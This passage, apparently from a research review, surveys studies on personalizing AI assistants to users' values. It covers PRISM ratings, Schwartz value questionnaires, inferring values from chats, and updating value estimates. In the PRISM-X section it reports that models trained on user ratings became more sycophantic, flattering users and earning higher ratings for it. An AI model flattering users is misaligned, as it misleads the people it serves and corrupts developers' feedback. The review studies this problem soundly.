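On average, participants rated helpfulness 90 out of 100 and factual accuracy 89. They rated reflecting their own values lowest, at 54, but these ratings also varied most. Many people apparently care little whether a chatbot shares their values, though some care a great deal.

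### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested whether these priorities predict ratings. They analyzed 29,347 replies to opening messages, rated by 1,396 people. They first converted each person's sliders into relative priorities, much as researchers center value scores. In simplified form, their model is

rating = conversation average + sum over attributes of (b + g × priority) × attribute + other influences

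For each attribute, b is the weight the average person gives it, and g is the extra weight given by someone who considers it more important. If people reward what they say they care about, g should be positive.

The result depends on how one measures the attributes. Chen and colleagues first measured them by simple properties of the text, such as the density of numbers and names for factual accuracy and the number of cautionary phrases for safety. The average g was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08, so the true value could easily be zero. A g of 0.09 means that someone whose priority for an attribute is one standard deviation higher would give 0.09 extra points to a reply with one standard deviation more of it, whereas the best and worst replies in a conversation typically differed by 52 points.

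They then replaced the text measures with other people's impressions. For each of the 21 models, they averaged other participants' ratings of how factual, safe or creative its winning replies were. The average g was 0.93, with a standard error of 0.23. When they mismatched the attributes, for example by pairing someone's priority for safety with a model's creativity ratings, the average g fell to −0.06. So people who care more about factual accuracy do tend to favour models that others find factual.

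The first result is therefore better evidence about the text measures than about the participants. The density of numbers and names in a reply was almost unrelated to how factual people found it, and cautionary phrases were unrelated to how safe they found it. The second result is also limited, because it describes a model's reputation rather than a particular reply. A developer could use it to choose a model for a user, but not to help that model choose between two drafts.

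The slider for reflecting the participant's own values, the one most relevant to value questionnaires, did not clearly predict ratings with any measure. When other people's impressions were used to measure this attribute, g was 0.17 with a standard error of 0.29. This is unsurprising, since a model that reflects other people's values may not reflect the participant's. The reanalysis has no good test of this attribute.

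Some of the strongest influences on ratings were features that the survey had never mentioned:

| Feature of the reply | Change in rating per standard deviation | Meant to match a slider? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | No |
| Relevance to the message | +3.69 | Yes |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 | No |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | No |
| Coherence | +1.58 | Yes |
| Cautionary phrases | +0.05 | Yes |

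Participants may have preferred longer replies partly for their substance, since they also found them more factual and thought they covered more viewpoints. The original researchers had told the models to stay under 50 words, so a "long" reply in PRISM is a full paragraph. The preference for length may well disappear among replies of several pages.

### Predicting the next choice

For personalization, the practical question is whether information about a user improves predictions of her later choices. Chen and colleagues built a model from everyone's ratings and asked it which of two replies a person would rate higher in a conversation it had not seen. It was right 65.8% of the time. They then added information about the individual:

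| Change to the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 |
| Stated priorities, combined with models' reputations | +0.02 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| The person's written feedback on other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's taste for particular models | +0.13 |
| A better general model with no personal information | +1.11 |

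The largest gain from personal information was about one more correct prediction per 770 pairs. Improving the general model helped more than eight times as much.

Chen and colleagues found stable differences in what people prefer, especially in how much they reward length. If those differences are normally distributed, the estimates imply that about 9% of people prefer shorter replies. But it is hard to identify these people from a median of six conversations each. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at only .02 on average.

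*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) gives a much more optimistic estimate. It uses about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where visitors send a message, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for one. From these votes, the paper estimates how much people's tastes differ in accuracy, style and choice of model. It estimates that 9% of users prefer shorter replies, which agrees well with PRISM. It also estimates that 46% dislike emoji and that 42% prefer a reply without a table, although the average user likes tables.

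Fradkin and colleagues then simulated users with these tastes and had ten models answer 4,916 messages. A system served each user the reply it predicted she would like best. The researchers calculated how often she would prefer that reply to one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models for the average user. A system that always served Gemini's reply would score 50%.

| What the system uses | Predicted win rate |
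|---|---|
| The message and all ten replies | 54% |
| The same, plus 40 of the user's earlier choices | 60% |
| The same, plus the user's exact tastes | 65% |
| 40 earlier choices, to pick one model for all her messages | 53% |

Telling Gemini the user's strongest style preferences in plain language worked about as well as choosing among ten models, with a win rate of 68%. The gain vanished when the same replies were scored using another user's preferences, so the instructions were specific to the user. However, 42% of the improvement came from added links, and a link raises the score whether or not it works.

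These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Fradkin and colleagues treated every vote as coming from a different person, so they cannot distinguish lasting tastes from passing ones. Someone who wants a table on Monday and plain prose on Tuesday counts as two users with opposite tastes. The simulation then assumes that every user's tastes are permanent, which makes them easier to learn and more useful to store. A system that picks the best of ten replies also has more room to improve than one that predicts which of two replies a user will prefer.

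The studies are therefore compatible. People seem to differ enough for personalization to be worthwhile, but a few conversations reveal very little about any one person. A good questionnaire could in principle supply the missing information before the first conversation, but the PRISM slider questionnaire did not.

### How far this applies to Schwartz's values

The reanalysis is only indirect evidence about value questionnaires. PRISM did not include the PVQ, and its sliders concern the qualities of a response, whereas Schwartz's values are goals in life. Someone who puts security first in life may have no view on whether a chatbot should be creative.

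General values probably predict how people rate ordinary replies no better than stated preferences about responses do. "Responses should be factual" is much closer to a judgement about a response than "I want to live in secure surroundings" is, so if the first hardly helps to predict ratings, there is little reason to expect more from the second. In studies of everyday behaviour, general values also predict specific acts only weakly.

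But the test also put stated priorities at a disadvantage. Nearly everyone wants accurate and helpful answers, so those sliders could do little to distinguish people. Each priority was measured with a single slider, probably with a lot of error. Many of the conversations also involved no conflict between values. A profile that doesn't help in choosing between two explanations of photosynthesis might still help when one reply advises the woman to keep her job and the other advises her to leave.

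### Personalized models two years later

In September 2025, 530 of the PRISM participants came back to try models trained on their own earlier ratings. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of an AI model. Each participant talked to all four side by side, without knowing which was which, in four conversations on different subjects.

The first version was an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B. The second also received a description of the user in its prompt, either demographics alone or demographics plus a summary of earlier conversations and preferences. For half the participants, this prompted version used a larger Llama. Kirk and colleagues trained the third on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. The fourth was trained similarly but also learned a code for each user, as long as ten words or word fragments, which the system placed before every message.

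| Version | Share of first choices | Rating compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| User description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Trained on pooled ratings with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.78 |

Training on human ratings clearly helped, but most of the benefit came from other people's ratings. The personal code added about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, or a quarter of the total improvement. That gain was statistically reliable for ratings but only borderline for first choices.

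The pooled model may already have been partly personalized. Kirk and colleagues suggest that if people returned to the same topics, a model trained on the whole group could have learned what people with those interests tend to like. The gap between pooled and personalized models might be larger among users who ask the same question but want different answers.

Prompting did worse than no personalization at all. This is a concern for systems that put a value profile in the prompt, particularly the one Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested on the same small Llama model. A closer match to a profile doesn't guarantee that users will like the advice. But the result doesn't show that prompting fails in general. The prompted version wrote shorter replies, which accounts for much of its poor performance. Kirk and colleagues also did little to optimize the prompts, none of which contained questionnaire scores,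 and they expect prompting to work better with leading models.

Both trained versions became more sycophantic: they agreed too readily and flattered users. An automatic rater scored them half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. They also acted more like a friend than a tool and gave more specific answers. Users gave higher ratings for all three changes. Each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating about 2.25 points higher, even among replies of similar length. At that rate, half a point would correspond to about 1.1 rating points, nearly as much as the personal code added. A developer who judges personalization by users' ratings could therefore mistake flattery for a better fit. That is a reason to want another standard, and an accurate value profile might be one.

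Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, self-described values and stated wishes for an AI. When it read the participant's actual conversations, it picked their favourite version 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite in only 68.8% of cases. The researchers did not test the simulation without the self-descriptions, so these may not explain its modest success. GPT-4o may have picked the longer and more specific replies that most people like.

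### What people wanted then and now

PRISM-X also shows how stable stated wishes for an AI are. Participants saw the instructions they had written for an ideal AI almost two years earlier, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences, even though the share of participants who used AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%.

When Kirk and colleagues invited participants to edit the old text, 47% did, changing about 121 characters on average. Some only corrected the wording, while others relaxed a rule or added an exception. Of 20 themes, only requests for personally tailored guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of people.

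The 92% figure probably overstates stability, because approving an old answer is easier than producing it again. A fairer test would have asked participants to write new instructions before seeing their old ones. Still, the procedure is sensible for an assistant, because showing a user her stored preferences and letting her correct them takes a minute, and nearly half of these participants found something to change.

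Participants also rated six ways in which an AI could learn about them. The scores combine how useful, comfortable and respectful of their autonomy they found each method:

| Source of information | Approximate acceptability (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | 76 |
| The user's ratings of responses | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
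| Facial expressions and eye movements | 36 |

The two methods that ask users directly averaged 74, and the four others averaged 53. A value questionnaire doesn't fit neatly into either group. Users answer it deliberately, which should make it more acceptable, but the system then uses a psychological profile, which respondents liked much less. The survey described psychological characteristics as mood, personality or mental health, so people may feel differently about values. It also didn't ask about a questionnaire that users fill in knowingly and whose results they can see.

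### Values as reasons for a preference

If values rarely influence which response people prefer, people should rarely mention values when they explain their choices. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, used a language model to sort the written feedback from PRISM's conversations about values and controversial issues. People cited agreement with their values in only 11.4% of the feedback, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness and 29.5% for factual accuracy.

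When the winning and losing replies expressed the most similar values, people mentioned values 5.7% of the time. Across the other three quarters of pairs, ordered by increasing difference, the share was 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4%. People were evidently more likely to cite values when the replies differed somewhat in the values they expressed, but larger differences did not raise the share further.

The feedback comes from PRISM, so it is not independent support for the reanalysis. The feedback may also understate the role of values. A woman who wants a secure income might call a cautious reply "helpful" because it dealt with her pension, without thinking of security as one of her values. Still, the finding shows that a developer cannot treat a preferred response as a record of the user's values.

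Yao and colleagues tested this more directly with their own data from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in the 21-item PVQ. They then chose realistic situations, selected the values that mattered in each, ranked those values and wrote the response they considered right. For each pair of values in a situation, the researchers compared the participant's ranking with the order in their questionnaire profile. The two matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

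Measurement error can explain only part of this. If people's priorities were the same in every situation, the 21-item version, with an average reliability of .57, would get the order right about 72% of the time, by the method used earlier for differences between scores. If the rankings in each situation were as unreliable as the questionnaire, the figure would be about 63%. Other features of the study probably lowered agreement further. Participants ranked only the values they had picked as relevant, which are harder to put in order, and a language model translated their choices into Schwartz's ten values.

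But priorities also seem to shift with the subject. Participants gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity in questions about personal life choices, but gave conformity more weight in questions about law and justice. A general profile averages over such differences, so a version of the PVQ reworded to ask about work would probably be more informative for the job offer.

### When a profile does not imply a preference

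Some preferences have no obvious connection to anything in a user's profile. For example, whether someone is outgoing might affect which way of coping with stress suits her, but her stories about work and sport wouldn't mention it. *VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases with 3,504 invented users. Each user's chat history contains indirect clues to a personality trait. The user then describes an upsetting event, and the model should offer a coping strategy that suits that trait.

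Six language models chose the right type of strategy 21% of the time on average without any chat history. They averaged 18% with the full history and 24% with a summary of it. Training on thousands of examples did not help, with an average of 18%. But the trained models that the researchers examined more closely were right every time when the history explicitly stated which strategy the user preferred.

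Most of the difficulty is in predicting preferences from traits. When Jiang and colleagues supplied the information about the user and the situation that models would otherwise have had to infer, accuracy rose to 57–68%. The models still had not fully learned which strategies go with which traits.

An assistant that uses value scores has to make a similar inference, from "security: high" to what the woman would like to hear about a job with eight months of funding. This is easier than inferring coping strategies from sport, because security and a permanent job are related in meaning. But the score doesn't show whether she wants a firm recommendation, a list of risks or help making the riskier option safe.

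The benchmark doesn't measure how often real users would be dissatisfied. Its correct answers, including those the models failed to guess, come from average associations between personality and coping, not from preferences that real people expressed. Real people with the same trait may want different things. Jiang and colleagues regard such associations as weak starting assumptions for new users, which should not override what a user says directly. The same caution applies to values, because a model could perfectly infer what people with a given values profile typically prefer and still be wrong about a particular person with that profile.

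### Responses that match people's own thinking

There is also evidence that PVQ scores relate to how people react to AI responses. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) collected 104 questions from chatbot logs, a Reddit forum on personal conflicts and an advice column. GPT-4o wrote five responses to each question, from deliberately different points of view. A total of 681 people, about 46 per response, judged how similar responses were to their own thoughts and then filled in the 21-item PVQ.

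The researchers correlated these judgements with each of the ten values. Of the 5,200 correlations, 549 were statistically significant and stronger than .3 in either direction. So for some responses, people who scored high on a value were noticeably more or less likely to recognize their own thinking.

Some of these correlations must be accidental. With 46 people, about 4% of unrelated pairs, or about 220 of the 5,200, would pass the same threshold by chance. The observed number is two and a half times as high, so chance cannot explain all of them. But the correlations that passed are also inflated, because random error pushed many of them above the threshold. If the true correlations are normally distributed around zero, the observed number implies a typical strength of only about .11, though a few responses could have much stronger correlations.

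Unless the researchers centered the value scores, shared answering habits may have contributed as well, because both tasks used the PVQ's six answer options.

Han and colleagues had first asked GPT-4o to write responses that each expressed one particular value. Only 11.25% of these passed a test of whether they appealed more to people who held that value more strongly. The test was strict because it required a correlation above .3. With 46 raters, a true correlation of .2 would produce a result that high only about a quarter of the time. Even so, a response that a language model considers an expression of security is evidently not always one that security-minded people agree with, which should concern anyone who steers a model towards a value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh relied on a language model to judge which values a response expressed, so their measure cannot detect this problem.

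### Why both results can hold

The findings from PRISM and Value Portrait concern different judgements, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Participants in Value Portrait judged whether a response resembled their own thoughts, while those in PRISM judged how good it was. People's ratings of quality can depend on how clear and thorough a response is, whether or not they agree with it.

A value can help predict whether people agree with a response and still be nearly useless for predicting whether they prefer it. Suppose a value correlates at .3 with agreement, and agreement correlates at .3 with preference, because accuracy, length and clarity matter more to preference. If the value affects preference only through agreement, it correlates with preference at .3 × .3, or .09. A developer who knew whether someone scored above or below average on the value could then correctly guess whether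 she likes the response more than most people do about 53% of the time.

The studies also used different kinds of responses. Han and colleagues selected questions where values matter and asked for contrasting viewpoints. In PRISM, four models answered whatever the participant had typed, and their replies could easily give the same advice at different lengths. People's values can't influence their choice between responses that reflect the same values. This suggests that a value profile would help most with the rare requests where good answers recommend different things, as with the job offer.

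People may not prefer the AI responses that their value profiles would suggest. In a study by Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, participants chose among three AI advisors. They picked one whose decision suited the value they scored higher on 60% of the time, compared with the 67% expected from choosing at random.

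## Combining questionnaire scores with other evidence about a user

A questionnaire score that only weakly predicts preferences can still be a useful first estimate if the assistant revises it as better evidence comes in. Poole and Jahanbakhsh convert a person's 57 answers into 19 scores once and then use those scores without revising them. A per-user value model could instead store a current estimate and its typical error for each value, and update both with each new piece of evidence.

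### Weighting evidence by its precision

The standard way to combine two estimates is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its typical error:

new estimate = (precision₁ × estimate₁ + precision₂ × estimate₂) / (precision₁ + precision₂)

new error = 1 / √(precision₁ + precision₂)

Suppose the woman with the job offer scores 1.0 point above the average user on stimulation. Before she answered, the best guess was that she was average, or 0 on this scale. If true scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, that guess has a precision of 1 / 0.7², or 2.04. A questionnaire with a standard error of 0.5 points has a precision of 1 / 0.5², or 4. Weighting each by its precision gives a combined estimate of (2.04 × 0 + 4 × 1.0) / 6.04, or about 0.66 points above average.

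The estimate shrinks toward the average because high scores are more often too high than too low. Among people who score +1.0, more have a true score of +0.6 than +1.4.

Over the next few months, she reacts to the assistant's suggestions like someone with an average taste for novelty. If this evidence points to 0 with an error of 0.4, its precision is 6.25, slightly more than everything the assistant had before, and the estimate falls by about half:

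| Stage | Estimate | Typical error | Weight of the average user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answers | 0 | 0.70 | 100% |
| After the questionnaire | +0.66 | 0.41 | 34% |
| After the later evidence | +0.33 | 0.29 | 17% |

These formulas are correct only if the errors are independent. Suppose the later evidence consists of 30 messages, each with an error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the average of all 30 has an error of 0.37. But if she wrote them all during one bad month at work and their errors correlate at 0.3, the average has an error of 1.14. An assistant that ignored the correlation would give these messages nearly ten times too much weight.

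Estimates also become less certain with age. If s is the yearly stability of true scores, then after each year without new evidence

estimate ← s × estimate

error² ← s² × error² + (1 − s²) × spread²

With the drift of about 2% a year found in the Dutch panel, her estimate of +0.66 with an error of 0.41 becomes +0.61 with an error of 0.47 after five years. At the Millennials' 4%, it becomes +0.54 with an error of 0.52. The error never exceeds 0.7, the uncertainty about someone who has answered nothing. New evidence changes the old estimate more because that estimate has become less precise. After five years at the slower rate, the same later evidence would lower the estimate to +0.26 instead of +0.33.

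### Which average to shrink towards

If a developer replaced the average user with the average person of the same country, age or gender, two people with identical answers would get different profiles because they belong to different groups. One reason to measure values instead of relying on demographics was to avoid that kind of stereotyping.

Using group averages also brings back the comparability problem. Suppose two users both have a centered score of −0.5 on tradition, but the average is −0.94 in her country and −0.33 in his, which are realistic figures for the 49 cultural groups. If the countries really differ in how much they value tradition, the estimates should be −0.65 for her and −0.44 for him, so he values tradition more. But if the whole difference between the averages comes from translation, she answered higher than her compatriots and he answered lower than his, so her estimate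 should be about 0.4 points above his. The averages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Adding a user's country to the questionnaire scores would improve the estimate only slightly. If country explained 5% of the variance in true scores, using it would reduce the error remaining after the questionnaire from 0.407 to 0.403.

Using the same averages for all users avoids unequal treatment, but it still pulls unusual people's scores towards what is typical. Centered scores are usually around 0.3 for personal security and −0.15 for stimulation. If a user scores 0.4 on security and 0.5 on stimulation, shrinking each score towards its average gives 0.37 and 0.28, which reverses their order. The reversal is only barely justified statistically, because the chance that the user really puts security first is about 56%. An assistant that kept only the new order would still be relying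 on a weak guess.

### Values inferred from text

Users write a great deal to their assistants, so text is the easiest further evidence to collect. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Generative Psychometrics for Values. A language model splits a text into short, self-contained statements about the writer, such as "desire to perform well on the next exam". A second model, trained for the purpose, judges whether each statement is relevant to a given value and whether it supports or opposes that value. A relevant statement's score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition. A person's score on the value is the average over all relevant statements.

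The method takes context into account better than older programs that count words from a dictionary. In one example, a schoolchild finds some money and gives it to a police officer. A dictionary program counts "money" towards power, while the new method classifies the act as benevolence.

It is less clear that the method can tell people apart. When Ye and colleagues applied it to 791 blogs, 86.6% of the individual readings agreed with the blogger's own average, which they take as a sign of stability. But most bloggers seem to support most values. Average scores for benevolence, self-direction and stimulation were between about 0.7 and 0.8, so at least 85% of those readings were positive. Readings would therefore usually agree with a blogger's average even if all the bloggers had the same values.

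The scores also hardly correlated with those from a dictionary. For the four higher-order groups, the correlations were .04 to .09, and with 791 blogs, anything below about .07 could easily be chance. The dictionary scores may be the inaccurate ones, but then they cannot be used to confirm that the new method works. Ye and colleagues also found the expected average differences between men and women, which is useful evidence about groups. They did not compare the scores with the bloggers' own answers to a questionnaire.

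Chen and Ye (2025), in *From Affect to Values*, did make that comparison for a Chinese dictionary of 8,906 words. They asked 230 people to write about their guiding principles and the activities they would like to pursue, and to fill in the 21-item PVQ. The program counted words related to each value and reversed the count in negated sentences. The correlations with people's raw questionnaire scores were weak:

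| Value | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Stimulation | .19 |
| Self-direction | .17 |
| Benevolence | .16 |
| Universalism | .16 |
| Achievement | .14 |
| Conformity | .08 |
| Power | .04 |
| Hedonism | −.02 |
| Tradition | −.09 |
| Security | −.11 |

With centered scores, the correlation for security was −.18, so people who used more security words tended to give security a lower priority. Chen and Ye suggest that values such as tradition and conformity may have a different meaning in Chinese culture. Earlier studies with an English dictionary found somewhat higher correlations, from −.07 to .33. But the participants were writing about what guides their lives, which should reveal more about their values than a request to fix a spreadsheet.

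A weak correlation can be converted into an error and used in the updating rule. After correction for the short questionnaire's unreliability, a correlation of .19 implies an error of about 2.7 points for the text score, compared with 0.5 for the questionnaire. The text score would get about 2% of the weight when combined with the woman's +0.66. Even a correlation of .33 would raise its weight to only about 7%.

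Language models that read whole conversations may do better. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people in their twenties chatted with a friendly chatbot for up to several weeks, and a language model then filled in the 57-item PVQ for them. It matched their own answers exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered 5 would come within one point of everyone who chose 4, 5 or 6.

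The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition, and it gave low scores to values that users had not mentioned. One man rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never mentioned it. When he read the model's explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. More chat would not necessarily correct such errors, since people may never discuss national security with a chatbot however much they care about it.

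In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants thought the chart based on their own answers represented them better than the model's chart. The five who preferred the model's included a woman who had misread some questions and another who said she tended to choose the middle of the scale, so chats can correct some questionnaire errors. Chats also contain details that scores leave out. When a model answered questions on participants' behalf, they found the answers based on their chats slightly more like themselves than those based on their questionnaire scores, although Yun and colleagues note that these ratings reflected the tone of the answers as well as the opinions in them.

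Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, deal with silence more carefully. Their system reads a person's chats with friends, family and colleagues, and the language model must answer "no data" when a conversation contains no evidence about a value. Without that option, the model gave low ratings to values that simply hadn't come up. Each remaining rating, from 1 to 5, gets a weight:

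weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight) × confidence

Insight is how much the conversation reveals about the person's values overall, and confidence is how clearly it shows this value, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A rating of 5 with an insight of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.76. A rating of 2 with an insight of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.11. The weighted average is 4.6, compared with 3.5 if both ratings counted equally. This resembles weighting by precision, but the weights come from the model's own estimates of its evidence, and its confidence can be high even when its rating is wrong.

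Koo and colleagues tested the system with 18 people and found that the values they expressed depended on whom they were writing to. Using only the values in a new conversation, the system identified the right chat 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance. An assistant that sees only a user's work requests may therefore mistake the values she expresses at work for her general priorities.

### Readers disagree about what a text expresses

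Inferring values from text also requires choosing whose interpretation to use, because readers can disagree about which values a text expresses. Epstein and colleagues showed readers social media posts, including one that pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone agreed that this post expressed concern for all people and had nothing to do with tradition, but only some read it as a reminder to be humble when judging others.

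The rank correlation between two readers was low (.20), even though all the readers had received training and passed a test. But Epstein and colleagues call it an extremely conservative measure. Many posts express almost no values, and if two readers each find a single but different value, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree that the other 17 are absent. On a scale from 0 to 6, a reader's ratings differed from the other readers' average by 1.1 points on average, which looks better but is still substantial disagreement.

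Training a model on the readers' shared judgements reduced that difference to 0.76 points. But a model that reliably reproduces the majority's reading can still misjudge a particular writer. Nobody asked the people who wrote the posts what they meant, which is what an assistant needs to know about its user. Readers disagreed most about humility, caring and dependability, so inferences about those values need particular caution.

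### Values that users set themselves

A system can let users set the weight of each value instead of estimating what they value. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for feeds on the social network X. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on all 19 values, and users set a slider for each value between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). The system multiplied each post's scores by the user's weights, added the results, and put the posts with the highest totals first.

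Participants also filled in the 57-item PVQ. Among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders, the average correlation between a person's questionnaire scores and slider positions was .39. The correlation was positive for 93.6% of them but statistically significant for only 38.3%. That share is low partly because, with 19 values, a correlation has to exceed about .46 to be significant.

A correlation of .39 means that the questionnaire scores explain about 15% of the variation in a person's weights. The correlation may overstate how well a questionnaire could replace the sliders, because participants had filled in the PVQ shortly before and were told to create a feed that matched their values. One person's scores would also agree somewhat with a stranger's weights, since most people rate caring above power and probably prefer to read about it too.

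A difference between a user's questionnaire scores and the weights they set need not be an error in either. Someone may care a great deal about personal security and not want a feed full of burglary reports. As Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out, what people want to see may not match their personal values. The weights are best understood as instructions for one purpose, and an assistant should follow them for that purpose without assuming that they describe the user in general.

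Users can also find it hard to set weights. Some participants with all 19 sliders complained of too many options, although their ratings of the effort were not significantly higher. Participants later tried to tell their own feed from the standard one, with 50% accuracy expected by chance. Those who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, and those who had moved several were right 61.5% of the time. A user who adjusts many values may therefore be unable to tell whether the system is following those values.

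### What each source can contribute

| Source | What it can reveal | Cost to the user | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57-item PVQ | General priorities, including values the user never mentions | Four to eight minutes | About 0.5 points per value, plus any cultural bias |
| Word counts in text | Topics the user writes about | No time, some privacy | About 2.7 points for the best value in the Chinese study |
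| A language model reading chats | Circumstances, people and plans, as well as values that come up | No time, more privacy | More than one point on 36% of PVQ answers; silence can bias it |
| Weights the user sets | What the user wants from one system | Some effort, and knowledge of the values | Unknown; correlation of .39 with PVQ scores |
| Reactions to responses | What the user likes in practice | Almost none | Very large after a few conversations |
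| A direct question | What matters in the decision at hand | One interruption | Unknown; mood and wording affect the answer |

The errors are not strictly comparable, because the first three rows treat the user's general values as the truth and the others mostly concern something narrower. The questionnaire is still the most precise source that researchers have tested for general values. It is so much more precise than text that a developer who has questionnaire scores should use chats mainly to learn about the user's situation. If the woman mentions that she supports her parents, that fact is more useful for advice about the job than a slight change in her security score.

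Some preferences need no inference at all. Length strongly influenced ratings in PRISM, but a user who wants shorter replies can simply say so.

### When to ask the user

An assistant should ask when a wrong guess would cost the user more, on average, than the question. If her answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

chance of being wrong × cost of being wrong > cost of the question

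Suppose the estimates for stimulation and security each have an error of 0.29, so the difference between them has an error of 0.40. Their estimated order is then wrong about 21% of the time when the estimated gap is 0.33 points, and about 2% of the time when it is 0.8 points.

For a restaurant suggestion, a wrong guess might bother her twice as much as a question. Asking would then be worthwhile only if the assistant were wrong more than half the time, so it should suggest something without asking. If bad advice about the job would harm her a hundred times as much as a question would bother her, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 1%, and even the larger gap doesn't justify skipping the question. These ratios are invented, and a developer could only estimate the real ones roughly, but for major decisions the result hardly depends on the exact numbers.

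A question is pointless if no answer would change the advice. If the city has promised to keep the woman's post open for a year, trying the new job may make sense whether she puts security or stimulation first.

Strong conflict between sources is another reason to ask the user, and the updating rule doesn't detect it. In the earlier example, the questionnaire-based estimate of +0.66 and the later evidence of 0 differ by little more than their combined error of 0.57, so averaging them is reasonable. If the later evidence had been −1.0, the difference would have been almost three times that error. The rule would still return an estimate of −0.18, which fits neither source, with the same typical error of 0.29 as before. She may have changed, or one source may be measuring something else, and she is more likely than the assistant to know which.

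The assistant should also ask a question when the user hasn't filled in a questionnaire and a relevant value has never come up, or when she mentions a major change in her life. Adaptive questioning can help choose the most informative question. The question should usually be about the decision itself, since few people can say how much they value stimulation on a scale from 1 to 6. A question like "How bad would it be for you if the company ran out of money after eight months?" is easier to answer and more relevant to the advice.

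An assistant that wants independent evidence should also get the user's answer before showing her its own estimate, because the estimate can influence her answer. The man who doubted his own view of national security had just read a fluent explanation of why he didn't care about it.

Her answer should then count heavily in the advice about this job and much less in her stored profile. She may dread losing her income this year because she has just taken out a mortgage, yet still prefer an unplanned holiday to a package tour. The updating rule can account for this by assigning her answer a small error as evidence about the job offer and a large error as evidence about how much she values security in general.

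## Whether measured values should govern an assistant's advice

Suppose the woman's profile were accurate and showed that she values personal security well above stimulation. The assistant would still need a reason to recommend the city job on that basis.

### From a ranking to a recommendation

Written out in full, the argument for that recommendation has five steps:

1. She ranks security above stimulation in her life as a whole.
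2. The same ranking applies to this decision.
3. Staying would do enough for her security to outweigh what leaving would do for stimulation.
4. An assistant should favour the option that best serves the user's own values.
5. So the assistant should favour staying.

Even a perfect questionnaire would show only what a person's values are. Whether those values apply to a particular request for advice is doubtful, because Yao and colleagues found that people's priorities seem to shift with the subject.

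Third, a ranking doesn't show how much of one value a person would give up for another. Suppose she cares 1.5 times as much about security as about stimulation. She has enough savings for two years and the city would probably take her back, so staying adds only 1 unit of security, while leaving adds 2 units of stimulation. Weighted by how much she cares about each value, leaving scores 2 and staying scores 1.5, so leaving serves her values better even though she ranks security first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's prompt includes her top values but leaves the model to estimate these amounts.

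The fourth step is the one that measurement cannot establish, because it is a claim about what an assistant ought to do. Poole and Jahanbakhsh call Schwartz's values descriptive, neither good nor bad in themselves. That is a fair account of the theory, but it means the theory cannot justify letting her scores govern the advice.

Her ranking could get its authority from her welfare, if people are better off when their lives fit what they care about. It could also get it from her autonomy, since it is her life and her standards should decide. These reasons would conflict if a safe life made her miserable, because her welfare would then be a reason not to follow her ranking, while her autonomy would still be a reason to follow it. Both reasons also have limits, which three other users illustrate.

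### Three difficult users

A man with a high security score tells the assistant that he regrets turning down several offers and wants to become less cautious. His score is still correct, because the PVQ doesn't measure whether he likes being cautious. If the assistant steers its advice towards security, it will reinforce the trait he wants to change. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a wish like his a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. People also act on such desires. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who practises an art form to appreciate it better.

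The developer could let him raise his stimulation score by hand. That might improve the advice, but the number would be a goal he has set, and evidence about how well the PVQ measures values would no longer apply to it. His measured scores would still help with planning. Someone who cares this much about security will probably find a sudden resignation very hard, so the assistant might suggest three months of unpaid leave first.

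The second user puts security first because her family twice lost its home when she was a child. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argued that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them. Someone who could never safely take a risk may stop wanting anything that requires one. An assistant that defers to this user's security score could help keep her in the position hardship put her in.

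But it would be worse to discount her score because of its origin. A comfortable childhood shapes people's values too, and an assistant that distrusted only the effects of hardship would take poor people's values less seriously than rich people's. She may also know better than most what it is like to run out of money. The assistant can more usefully ask whether the danger still exists. If she has no savings, her caution is sensible. If she now has two years of savings, the assistant can work out how long they would last and let her decide whether she still wants to be so careful.

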